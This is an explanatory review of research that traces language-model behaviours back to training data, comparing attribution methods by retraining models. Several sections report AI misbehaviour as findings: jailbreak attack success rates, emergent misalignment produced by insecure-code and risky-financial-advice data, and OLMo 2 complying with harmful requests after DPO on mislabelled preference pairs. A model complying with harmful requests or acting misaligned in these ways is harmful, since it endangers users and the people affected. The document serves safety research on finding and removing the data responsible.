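Reddy and colleagues themselves tested removal. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a dataset for instruction tuning, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top fifth and trained three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the rest, with three random seeds each. For comparison, they also removed the fifth that a language model judged least safe. A standard jailbreak attack then succeeded at these rates:

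| Model | All data | Judge's fifth removed | Top-scored fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing the top-scored fifth also worked better than removing a random fifth or the fifth that He and colleagues' score selected, and the models' general abilities stayed about the same. Retraining therefore confirmed the attribution for the group as a whole. But the attack success rate fell by only 15 to 22 per cent of its original value. The study also compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the loss since the earlier checkpoint was due to the removed data.

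The group contained about 188,000 examples, which suggests interference more than the effect of a few examples that strongly counteracted the behaviour. The removed examples included more failed program runs and more arithmetic word problems than expected by chance. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they did not retrain the model with only those examples removed.

Another of their experiments shows that a single example's score can reveal little. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 matching examples of secure code. They scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 per cent of the time for a Mistral model. At 60 per cent, one example's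 score is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing insecure code from secure code, although averages over thousands of examples would still differ clearly.

### Predicting what an update will erase

Some researchers start from a known update and predict what the model will forget. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024), each update used only one example, so the cause of any forgetting was clear. Jin and Ren corrected one of the model's wrong answers, then checked which of 3,600 examples sampled from earlier training it now got wrong.

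In one case, researchers corrected the model on a question about research methods, and it then stopped recognising that two questions about losing weight were duplicates. The correction greatly lowered the model's scores for the words "not" and "duplicates", which made no difference to the question about research methods. About a tenth of the change carried over to the weight-loss questions, where it turned a 0.07 lead for "duplicates" into a 0.07 lead for "not". The update was the same for every earlier example, but this one flipped because its two scores were so close.

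How easily a model forgets an example often matters more than which new example it has just learned. For FLAN-T5-Large with all parameters trained, a baseline that only counted how often other updates had made the model forget an example predicted forgetting with an F1 score of 48 out of 100. A classifier that also considered the new example reached 52. A first-order estimate from the model's representations reached 13, although it had reached 68 when the update changed only the last layer. The new example mattered more for BART0, an older model, where the classifier reached 67 and the baseline 56.

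In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied forgetting caused by whole tasks rather than single examples. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 tasks and measured the loss on up to about 140,000 pretraining documents. They then assigned one number to each task and one to each document, and predicted forgetting by multiplying the two. This formula explained over half of the variation in forgetting. Under it, the same documents are forgotten most whichever task the model learns. Gradient dot products between tasks and documents had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual forgetting.

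To first order, the dot product of a document's gradient with the actual change in the parameters should equal the change in loss, but even these two had a correlation of about zero. This may be because the loss on something the model has already learned is nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero even though a larger step can raise the loss. The gap between the log-probabilities of two answers doesn't flatten like this, so it is a better measure of a lost behaviour.

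But a better measure is not enough for a whole run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to the parameters during LoRA runs of 40 or 80 steps and measured how the gap for each fact responded. At a low learning rate, their linear model predicted the effects of further small changes with a correlation of at least 0.97. But five predictions of forgetting they based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on.

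The linear model was better at showing which facts were safe. For just under a third of the facts, the response to parameter changes shifted too little during the run to close the gap, and the model forgot none of them in 44,976 trials. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing some of the results, but a bound based on it also held in 43 new conditions. All the runs used SGD, and with Adam the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

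### Scoring data that the window lacked

A ranking of the examples in the window can't include the ones that are missing. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that influence is relative to a chosen change in the data, and that exact rankings for different changes may differ. For missing data, the change is an addition, so one inserts each candidate from earlier training data at some step of the window with a weight of zero, and computes how the behaviour would change as the weight increased. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to estimate the effects of additions as well as removals, and gradient dot products can score any text, including text outside the window.

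A candidate's score depends on the step at which one adds it. When the model refuses 88 per cent of the time, the slope of the loss on a refusal with respect to r has a magnitude of only 0.12, because the model has little left to learn from it. Once the refusal rate has fallen to 27 per cent, the magnitude is 0.73. Scores from the earlier checkpoint alone would make refusals look almost useless, so it is better to score candidates at several points in the window.

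A behaviour can also fade when no training example weakens it. Weight decay in AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whatever the batch contains. At 0.1 per cent per step, it would reduce r from 2 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps if no example pushed r back up. Adding refusals to the training data could prevent this loss, although no removal score could explain it.

*Replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data, works as a retraining check for missing data. In the experiments on correcting errors, Jin and Ren measured the percentage of earlier correct answers that a model lost after a series of corrections:

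| Old examples replayed | BART0 | FLAN-T5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| random | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| those forecast to be forgotten | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| those actually forgotten | 0.9% | 0.03% |

Replaying the examples identified by the forecasts prevented far more forgetting than replaying the same number of random ones. However, the added data doesn't have to come from the original training set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model itself could replace pretraining data for this purpose, mostly in models with up to 46 million parameters. Luo and colleagues preserved the representations of the deleted grammar rules without any old data, by pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values. So if adding certain examples prevents the loss, that doesn't prove that their absence caused it.

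## How well do the scores predict what retraining shows?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from the researchers who proposed each method, and many come from image classifiers or short fine-tuning runs. More recent studies examine where attribution fails on language models. In several, the researchers controlled the contents of the training data and retrained models without part of it. The results depend heavily on the length of the window and on how closely the attribution formula matches the training procedure.

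### Unrolling while a model learns arithmetic

In the MathaMAGICal experiments, Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models learning a new skill. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mix of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic data was of four types. Worked examples solved a two-step problem line by line, in the same format as the test. Verbal procedures described such a solution in English, and code traces showed it as assignments to a variable. Primitive facts were isolated single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176.

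Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but none required adding and then multiplying. All 200 test problems required this missing order. Models that had seen no arithmetic solved none of them, while the 152-million-parameter model eventually solved all 200. Lee and colleagues used MAGIC to score each block of 512 training tokens by how it affected the loss on the test solutions.

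Scoring the smaller model's whole run of 30,518 steps failed because the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew too large for a standard 32-bit number, which can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. At 0.45 per cent, it grows by a factor of 1.6 over 100 steps and by a factor of more than 10⁵⁹ over the whole run. The scores for 45 per cent of the blocks came out as infinite or undefined.

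The researchers then capped the length of this gradient as it was propagated backward, which made every score finite. But the LDS was 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure is based on just 12 reruns, so neither is clearly different from zero. Capping also shrinks the scores of earlier blocks relative to later ones, so the scores are no longer the slope of the outcome with respect to each block's weight.

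Short windows worked far better. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues placed four windows around the time when the skill emerged. Each started from a saved checkpoint and trained for 100 steps on blocks the model had not seen. They repeated each window 48 times, leaving out a random 1 per cent of the blocks each time:

| Start of the window | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
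|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| As it appeared | 17 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| As it formed | 89 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Once it was present | 174 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

Three of these match the best results for short fine-tuning, even though the model was learning something new. The result is weakest for the window in which the skill first appeared, which is the window people would most want to explain.

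On the smaller model, accuracy fell quickly as the window grew longer. With 256 blocks per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. These figures don't establish a general limit of 100 or 200 steps, because batch size also mattered and the experiments did not separate its effect from that of window length. With 512 blocks per batch, the LDS was at least 0.97, but the windows lasted only 25 steps. With 64 blocks per batch, the same data take eight times as many steps, and the LDS was 0.08. A 100-step window with 128 blocks per batch had an LDS of 0.85, higher than one of the 100-step windows with 256.

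The scores also depended on the small constant that MAGIC adds under the square root in Adam's update. Without it, the scores were not finite. With a constant of 0.000001, the LDS was 0.96. With 0.0001, the model no longer learned arithmetic, so there was no arithmetic ability to trace to the training data.

These results may not carry over to two existing checkpoints, because the windows were new branches of training rather than stretches of the original run. The larger model's original run used 64 blocks per batch, while its windows used 512 and a constant learning rate. Replaying 100 of the original steps might have given a lower LDS, since the small model's window with 64 blocks per batch failed. It is therefore worth using some reruns to measure the LDS for the window being studied.

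Lee and colleagues also scored the blocks with gradient dot products at each window's starting checkpoint. On the same reruns, the LDS of these scores was between −0.08 and 0.10 for four windows of the smaller model. For two windows of the larger model, it was 0.13 and 0.21. Yet the ranking looked sensible by eye, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

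The dot products were gradient tracing in its simplest form, with one checkpoint and no correction for Adam. The researchers also planned to test SOURCE, but it did not finish within their 24-hour limit. A method that needs less compute than MAGIC might therefore do much better than the dot products, though not as well as MAGIC.

### Matching the formula to the optimizer

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of methods that follow the training run into three classes. *Config-level* errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations in the calculation. *System-level* errors come from rounding and hardware.

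The main config-level error is assuming the wrong optimizer. TracIn and data value embeddings assume SGD, but AdamW divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose gradients are usually around 1 for one parameter and around 0.01 for another. Under AdamW, an example with a gradient of 1 on the first parameter moves it about as far as an example with a gradient of 0.01 moves the second. Under the SGD formula, the first movement would be 100 times larger.

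Momentum adds a timing error because it spreads each example's contribution over many steps. With the usual setting of 0.9, 10 per cent of the contribution takes effect on the example's own step, 9 per cent on the next, 8.1 per cent on the one after, and so on. By the later checkpoint, an example used on the last step has made only 10 per cent of its contribution, and one used ten steps from the end has made 65 per cent, but the SGD formula counts both in full. A large gradient also raises the running average of squared gradients, which makes later updates to that parameter smaller, whichever examples they use, so removing the example makes those updates larger.

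AdamW-influence takes the example out of the batch gradient and follows the consequences through the parameters and both running averages. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. To test it, Deng and colleagues left out one example from one step, continued the training and measured the change in loss. For the language models, they did this for 50 examples and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects:

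| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula's gain comes from matching the optimizer used in training, so it is not better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.94 and the AdamW formula 0.45.

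Even with the right formula, the error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps after the omission. For GPT-2 at the higher learning rate, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 when doubling the data lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps. At the lower rate, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. For the digit classifier trained with AdamW, the correlation was 0.95 at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.04 at 1 × 10⁻². But for examples used just before the end of training, the ranking within each batch was nearly perfect at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues examined.

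The same trade-off appeared when they used the scores to choose training examples for the digit classifier. Scoring an example by its effect several steps later captures more of its consequences but adds error. Of the intervals they tried, 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

In the digit classifier, most of the remaining error was in the estimated change in the parameters, δ. Deng and colleagues derived an approximation for the error that step t adds to parameter i:

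ηₜ × ( |δₜ|² / √vᵢ + [Hₜδₜ]ᵢ² / vᵢ )

Here vᵢ is Adam's running average of squared gradients for that parameter. Both terms contain the square of δ, so an example that moves the parameters twice as far adds about four times the error on every later step. Ranking examples by the sum of these terms gave a correlation between 0.83 and 0.89 with their ranking by actual error. Computing the sum requires no retraining, so it could be used to identify which scores to distrust, although Deng and colleagues tested it only on small image classifiers.

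They attribute the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but some of it may arise because AdamW-influence also builds its Hessians from products of gradients and, in the language models, uses only a random selection of gradient entries. MAGIC makes the first-order approximation too, but it computes the derivative exactly. In the arithmetic windows it reached an LDS of 0.99 over 100 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is loose, because those tests used much larger batches and removed 1 per cent of the data instead of one example, but it suggests that shortcuts in the calculation can cause as much error as the first-order approximation.

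The correlation of 0.67 for Llama comes from a run of 64 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At 6 × 10⁻⁶, the correlation had already fallen to 0.28. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Tulu 3 in another experiment, they used a rate 80 times as high as in the 64-step run, so these scores would probably predict little about single examples in a more typical fine-tuning run.

### What a high LDS leaves open

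The random sets used to compute an LDS contain few of the top-ranked examples, so an LDS hardly tests the effect of removing those examples. In the larger model's arithmetic windows, each set had 256 of the 25,600 blocks, including on average fewer than three of the 256 highest-scoring blocks.

The measured changes were also small. Leaving out 1 per cent of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08 per cent in the first window and by about 1.1 per cent in the last two. An LDS of 0.99 means that MAGIC put changes of this size in the right order. It doesn't show that MAGIC could predict the outcome of an intervention large enough to remove the skill.

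Within a window, the number of solved problems hardly changed either. The largest change in any window, at either model size, was from 1 to 8 out of 200. The larger model went from 0 to 174 over about 3,000 steps, most of them outside the windows. These tests support attributing a gradual fall in loss during learning to training data. Nobody has shown that adding up the attributions from a chain of short windows would explain the whole rise in accuracy.

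A method can have a high LDS and still give no information about much of the data. Suppose half the blocks are web text, and their effects on the arithmetic loss are typically a quarter the size of the other blocks' effects. Across random sets of blocks, web text then accounts for one seventeenth of the variance in the total effect. A method that scored the other blocks perfectly and gave every web block a zero would have a correlation of √(16/17), or about 0.97, with the reruns. To check the method's scores for web text, one would have to compute the LDS again from reruns that leave out only web blocks.

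### Single blocks and whole families

MAGIC's scores for single blocks did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or the small constant in Adam's update. The rank correlations between the windows' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. When the random seed differed, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5 per cent of blocks overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

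The scores can still be right for the run that produced them, but they are weak evidence about the training recipe. If the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.08, one would have to average the scores from about 46 runs to get a ranking that correlates at 0.8 with the average from another 46.

The kind of document did carry over. For each family, Lee and colleagues compared its share of the most helpful and most harmful 5 per cent of blocks with its share of all blocks. A ratio of 1 means no more than expected by chance. The next table gives these ratios for the window in which the skill appeared, and the results of a separate deletion experiment from the same checkpoint:

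| Deleted blocks | Ratio, most helpful | Ratio, most harmful | Problems solved after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.1 | 2.2 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.4 | 1.4 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.2 | 1.2 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples are over-represented at both ends of the score range because a block gets an extreme score if it has a large effect in either direction, and arithmetic blocks affect arithmetic more than web pages do. For instance, a worked example might make the model more likely to begin an answer with a 7, which lowers the loss on some test problems and raises it on others.

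A family can be over-represented at both ends of the ranking and still lower the loss overall. Suppose 100 of 800 blocks are worked examples, of which 55 lower the loss by 10 units each and 45 raise it by 10, while no other block changes it by more than 1. Worked examples then fill both the top and bottom 5 per cent, which are 40 blocks each. Their over-representation ratio is 8 at each end, but together they lower the loss by 100 units. Over-representation therefore measures how sensitive the behaviour is to a family, but is a poor guide to the family's total effect.

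The researchers measured the total effect by deleting 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and training on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds for each deletion. After they deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems. The average score of a family's blocks was small and changed sign from window to window, so adding up the scores would have done little to predict this effect, the largest in the study. This is not a strict test of the sums, because the deletion runs lasted much longer than the windows.

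The zero may also exaggerate the role of worked examples in learning arithmetic, because they were the only family written in the test's format. Some of these models solved up to 99 per cent of a set of problems written in symbols or in the verbal format, but at most 2 per cent of the same problems in ordinary English. A model trained without worked examples may therefore be able to do the arithmetic but not know how to lay out the answer. The result for primitive facts is better evidence of a contribution to arithmetic itself. They share neither the format nor the two-step structure, yet models trained without them still solved 22 fewer problems than models trained after random deletion.

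The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret, because the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent. Among the four arithmetic families, the order of the deletion effects matched the order of the ratios exactly. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so the match is encouraging but could be luck.

### Finding pretraining text that contains the answer

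Researchers have often applied influence functions to pretraining data, but the early results for facts were discouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise three. Akyürek and co-authors (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rarer shared words, was better than TracIn at finding the training texts that stated them. Chang and co-authors (2025) also found that BM25 beat their own influence method, TrackStar, at finding texts that state a fact. Ruis and co-authors (2025) found that, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, EK-FAC ranked the texts that supported a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

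These studies didn't establish by retraining that the model had learned the facts from those texts. Sindlinger and colleagues did, by comparing their models trained with and without the relevant sentences. For the test items that only the model with those sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached these shares:

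| What the model learned | Example | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |

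These shares come from rankings based on the contrast between a correct and an incorrect test sentence. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 beat every other method on reflexive pronouns, where all of its top ten sentences came from the removed set. It matched the best method on questions and did worse on everything else, including facts.

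Ranking a sentence from outside the removed set highly isn't necessarily a mistake, since most of those that K-FAC ranked highly for the grammatical constructions were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without these other sentences, so the percentages measure how well the methods find a particular kind of evidence, not how well the scores predict removal effects.

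The results for facts are the hardest to interpret. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts that the corpus supported by less than 4 percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts in the main corpus and 261 in a Wikipedia corpus. In the Wikipedia corpus, the best share of the top ten was 26 per cent. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned just one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. They used one seed per model, so some differences may be due to chance.

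### Planted facts, copies and distractors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts so that they knew which training documents had taught each one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on documents about made-up functions, each returning a constant value, and then asked the model what a given function returns. If N documents taught that fact, they scored a ranking by the fraction of those documents that appeared in its top N.

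With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 0.35 throughout. When the researchers added documents that copied the wording of the test question but described an unrelated function, TRAK dropped to almost zero. Keyword search did well because the function names were distinctive.

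Part of the decline with more documents may reflect the documents' true removal effects. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them has almost no effect, as with the ten copies in the toy model, so unrelated documents could outrank them. That ranking would be right about the effect of deleting one document, but it would fail to show where the model learned the fact.

But Yu and colleagues also found a defect they could fix. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token. The gradient of the ordinary loss, −log p, equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the *negative log-odds*, −log[p / (1 − p)]. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. The fine-tuned model now often gives a high probability to the token that states the fact, so that token contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Averaging over the rest of the document shrinks that contribution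 further.

Two remedies are to use log-odds gradients and to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test of gradient dot products with distractors and 50 documents per fact, log-odds gradients alone raised the score from 0.01 to 0.35, the ten-token rule alone raised it to 0.30, and the two together raised it to 1.00. In a retraining test on an older benchmark of real facts, log-odds gradients also improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and dot products by factors of up to 4.9.

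The factor of 1 − p understates how much the document could teach the model early in the window, when p was still low, although it correctly reflects how little one more step on the document would teach the model at the later checkpoint. Log-odds gradients partly make up for looking at the model only after it has learned the fact. But missing checkpoints can't be the whole problem, because TracIn and SOURCE use information from during training and also did badly here.

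*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on practical tasks. No method was best on every task, and simpler tools, such as a language model that classifies each example, sometimes did as well or better. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. They did substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. Someone tracing a change in refusals faces this harder version of the task, because safety training data usually contain many similar requests, some answered and some refused.

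### Whether different methods agree

Investigators who can't afford retraining might instead run several methods and trust the examples on which they agree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how often such methods agree. They fine-tuned seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then compared 12 methods on 1,000 random documents per dataset. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate text model, and shared words.

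Methods that used different kinds of information mostly ranked the documents differently. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible, and the pattern was similar for all seven models. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using one kind of method as a low-compute filter for another. When they read some of the closest matches, they found that keyword search often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates.

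Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible rank correlation between two gradient-based methods, plain gradient similarity and influence functions. Yet when they picked two documents at random, the scores from one method were good at predicting which of the two the other method would rank higher. For methods of the same kind, the accuracy was often above 75 per cent. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

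High accuracy and an average correlation near zero together suggest a less reassuring explanation, that the methods agree on some queries or models and nearly reverse each other's rankings on others. For a single query, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If they order 75 per cent of the pairs the same way, tau is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, well above zero. But the prediction test fits a separate rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass with 100 per cent accuracy. For tracing a behaviour, such reversals are worse than a weak correlation, because one method's proponents are the other's opponents.

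Agreement between methods also doesn't show which one is right, since methods of the same kind can share the same error. In the arithmetic windows, the rankings from MAGIC and from gradient dot products correlated at between 0.00 and 0.16. Both methods put arithmetic among the most helpful blocks, and only the reruns showed that MAGIC's scores predicted the effect of removing data while the dot products did not.

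## Have attributions of post-training changes in language models held up?

The developers of the OLMo models publish the data and checkpoints from *post-training*, the stages such as SFT and DPO that follow pretraining. Outsiders can therefore trace an accidental change in behaviour to its training data, then retrain the model to check the answer. Two teams did this in 2026, and their results differed. Removing the top-ranked examples more than halved a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, but in OLMo 3 it mostly had no more effect than removing random examples.

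### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri traced compliance with harmful requests that include a harmless formatting instruction. They measured it on 120 such prompts from real users, with 100 answers to each. They used a language model to classify each answer as harmful or not, and a person who checked 500 of the classifications agreed with 91 per cent of them. OLMo 2 7B almost never gave harmful answers to these prompts before DPO, but did so 7.6 per cent of the time afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 25 per cent of the time after DPO.

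The behaviour change may stem from how the OLMo developers built the preference data. For each prompt, they sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the answer with the best grade as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. Whenever an answer that complied with a harmful request got a better grade than a refusal, DPO could train the model to comply. In the pairs most similar to the behaviour-change vector, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri consider these pairs mislabelled.

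They ranked all 378,341 pairs in three ways. The activation score is a pair's similarity to the behaviour-change vector. They also adapted LESS to the DPO loss, and had a language model rate how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. With the original data, 7.63 per cent of answers were harmful. With the altered data, the rates were:

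| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |

The removals are good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour, because all nine removals of selected pairs left a lower rate of the behaviour than any of the three random removals.

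The table is much weaker evidence about which ranking is best. The published margins of error are about half a percentage point or less, but they cover only the choice of test prompts, not differences between repeated training runs. The random removals give a rough idea of those differences, with rates ranging from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent even though at most 8 per cent of the data was removed. A one-point gap between two rankings could therefore be chance. The activation score did best with 30,000 pairs removed, but LESS and the judge did better with 3,000. Averaged over the three removal sizes, the judge left 3.7 per cent of answers harmful, the activation score 3.8 and LESS 4.2.

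LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000. The larger set includes the smaller one, so if the difference is real, the additional 18,000 pairs had, on balance, discouraged harmful answers. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking, while similarity between activations stays meaningful. They did not test this explanation.

The results of swapping are harder to interpret. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair's answers exactly reverses its gradient, so to first order a swap should have twice the effect of a removal. But with 3,000 pairs, swapping lowered the rate less than removal did for all three rankings. Xiao and Aranguri propose that corrected pairs must reach a minimum number to outweigh the noise in the rest. That would explain why swapping had a small effect, but not why it had a smaller effect than removal, because a swap also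 removes the original pair.

Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96 per cent. Random swaps weaken everything DPO teaches. DPO raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 53.8 to 72.5 per cent, but only to 68.5 per cent with the random swaps. Part of the 78 per cent reduction that Xiao and Aranguri report for swapping is therefore not due to the ranking. Compared with random changes of the same size, swapping the top 30,000 pairs by activation score lowered the rate by two thirds, and removing them lowered it by 57 per cent. Removing them had little effect on mathematics or on following instructions.

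The activation score cost about a tenth of the $320 for LESS, but that figure excludes the search for the 150 prompts used to compute the behaviour-change vector. The search generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts under four conditions. That made 3.2 million answers to judge, about four times as many as the preference data contain. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge did not need them.

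They also looked for source models whose answers appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. For instance, 1.9 per cent of the preferred answers from InternLM-2.5-20B were in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8 per cent for the dataset as a whole. Removing every pair with an answer from the four most over-represented models lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.33 per cent. The version that keeps the 150 vectors separate gave a slightly different four, and removing their pairs lowered the rate to 1.17 per cent, the lowest in the study. But those four models had written 92,622 of the preferred answers, so this removed at least a quarter of the data. Without a test that removes the same number of pairs at random, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right models.

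### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee got much less encouraging results in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They started from OLMo 3 7B after *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and SFT that used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1 per cent sample of OLMo 3's SFT data for reasoning models. A judge scored the answers to 100 questions for each of seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models:

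- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the documents with EK-FAC, a probe, a language model judge and a method that compares shifts in activations between the two checkpoints. They removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained from the mid-trained model and compared the result with that of removing documents at random.

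Removing the top-ranked documents had a clear effect only on refusal. For the other six behaviours, it was mostly no better than removing random ones. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a training run that had gone badly, and the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours too.

Removing the 2,500 top-ranked documents did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. This is particularly surprising because only about 50 documents, or 0.2 per cent, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The ranking could have missed some of these, so it would be worth removing exactly those 50. Rosser and Lee did test bold type directly, by deleting the bold markers from training documents, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

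The failures could mean that the rankings were bad, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on a mixture with a known cause. They combined 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which do not. Each method then removed 6,000 documents:

| Ranking | Financial documents among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
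|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find harmful documents whose removal eliminates a behaviour. EK-FAC did little better than random removal. It removed slightly more of the financial documents than the activation method did, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Either the documents EK-FAC missed were more harmful, or the results vary a lot between training runs.

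This test is easy, though. Half of the data caused the behaviour, and that half all came from one source, so a ranking that only recognised financial advice would have succeeded. The test shows that the judge and the probe can work, but not that they can find a few dozen relevant documents among 25,000.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the rankings were not the main problem. Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold type and comments about valid feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. If coding problems alone can produce a liberal lean, removing the political documents from a mixed dataset will not prevent it.

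Refusal was again the exception, because training on coding problems did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee added the 25 per cent of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned. Removing the top-ranked documents weakened refusal and adding them to other data produced it, which together is stronger evidence than either result alone.

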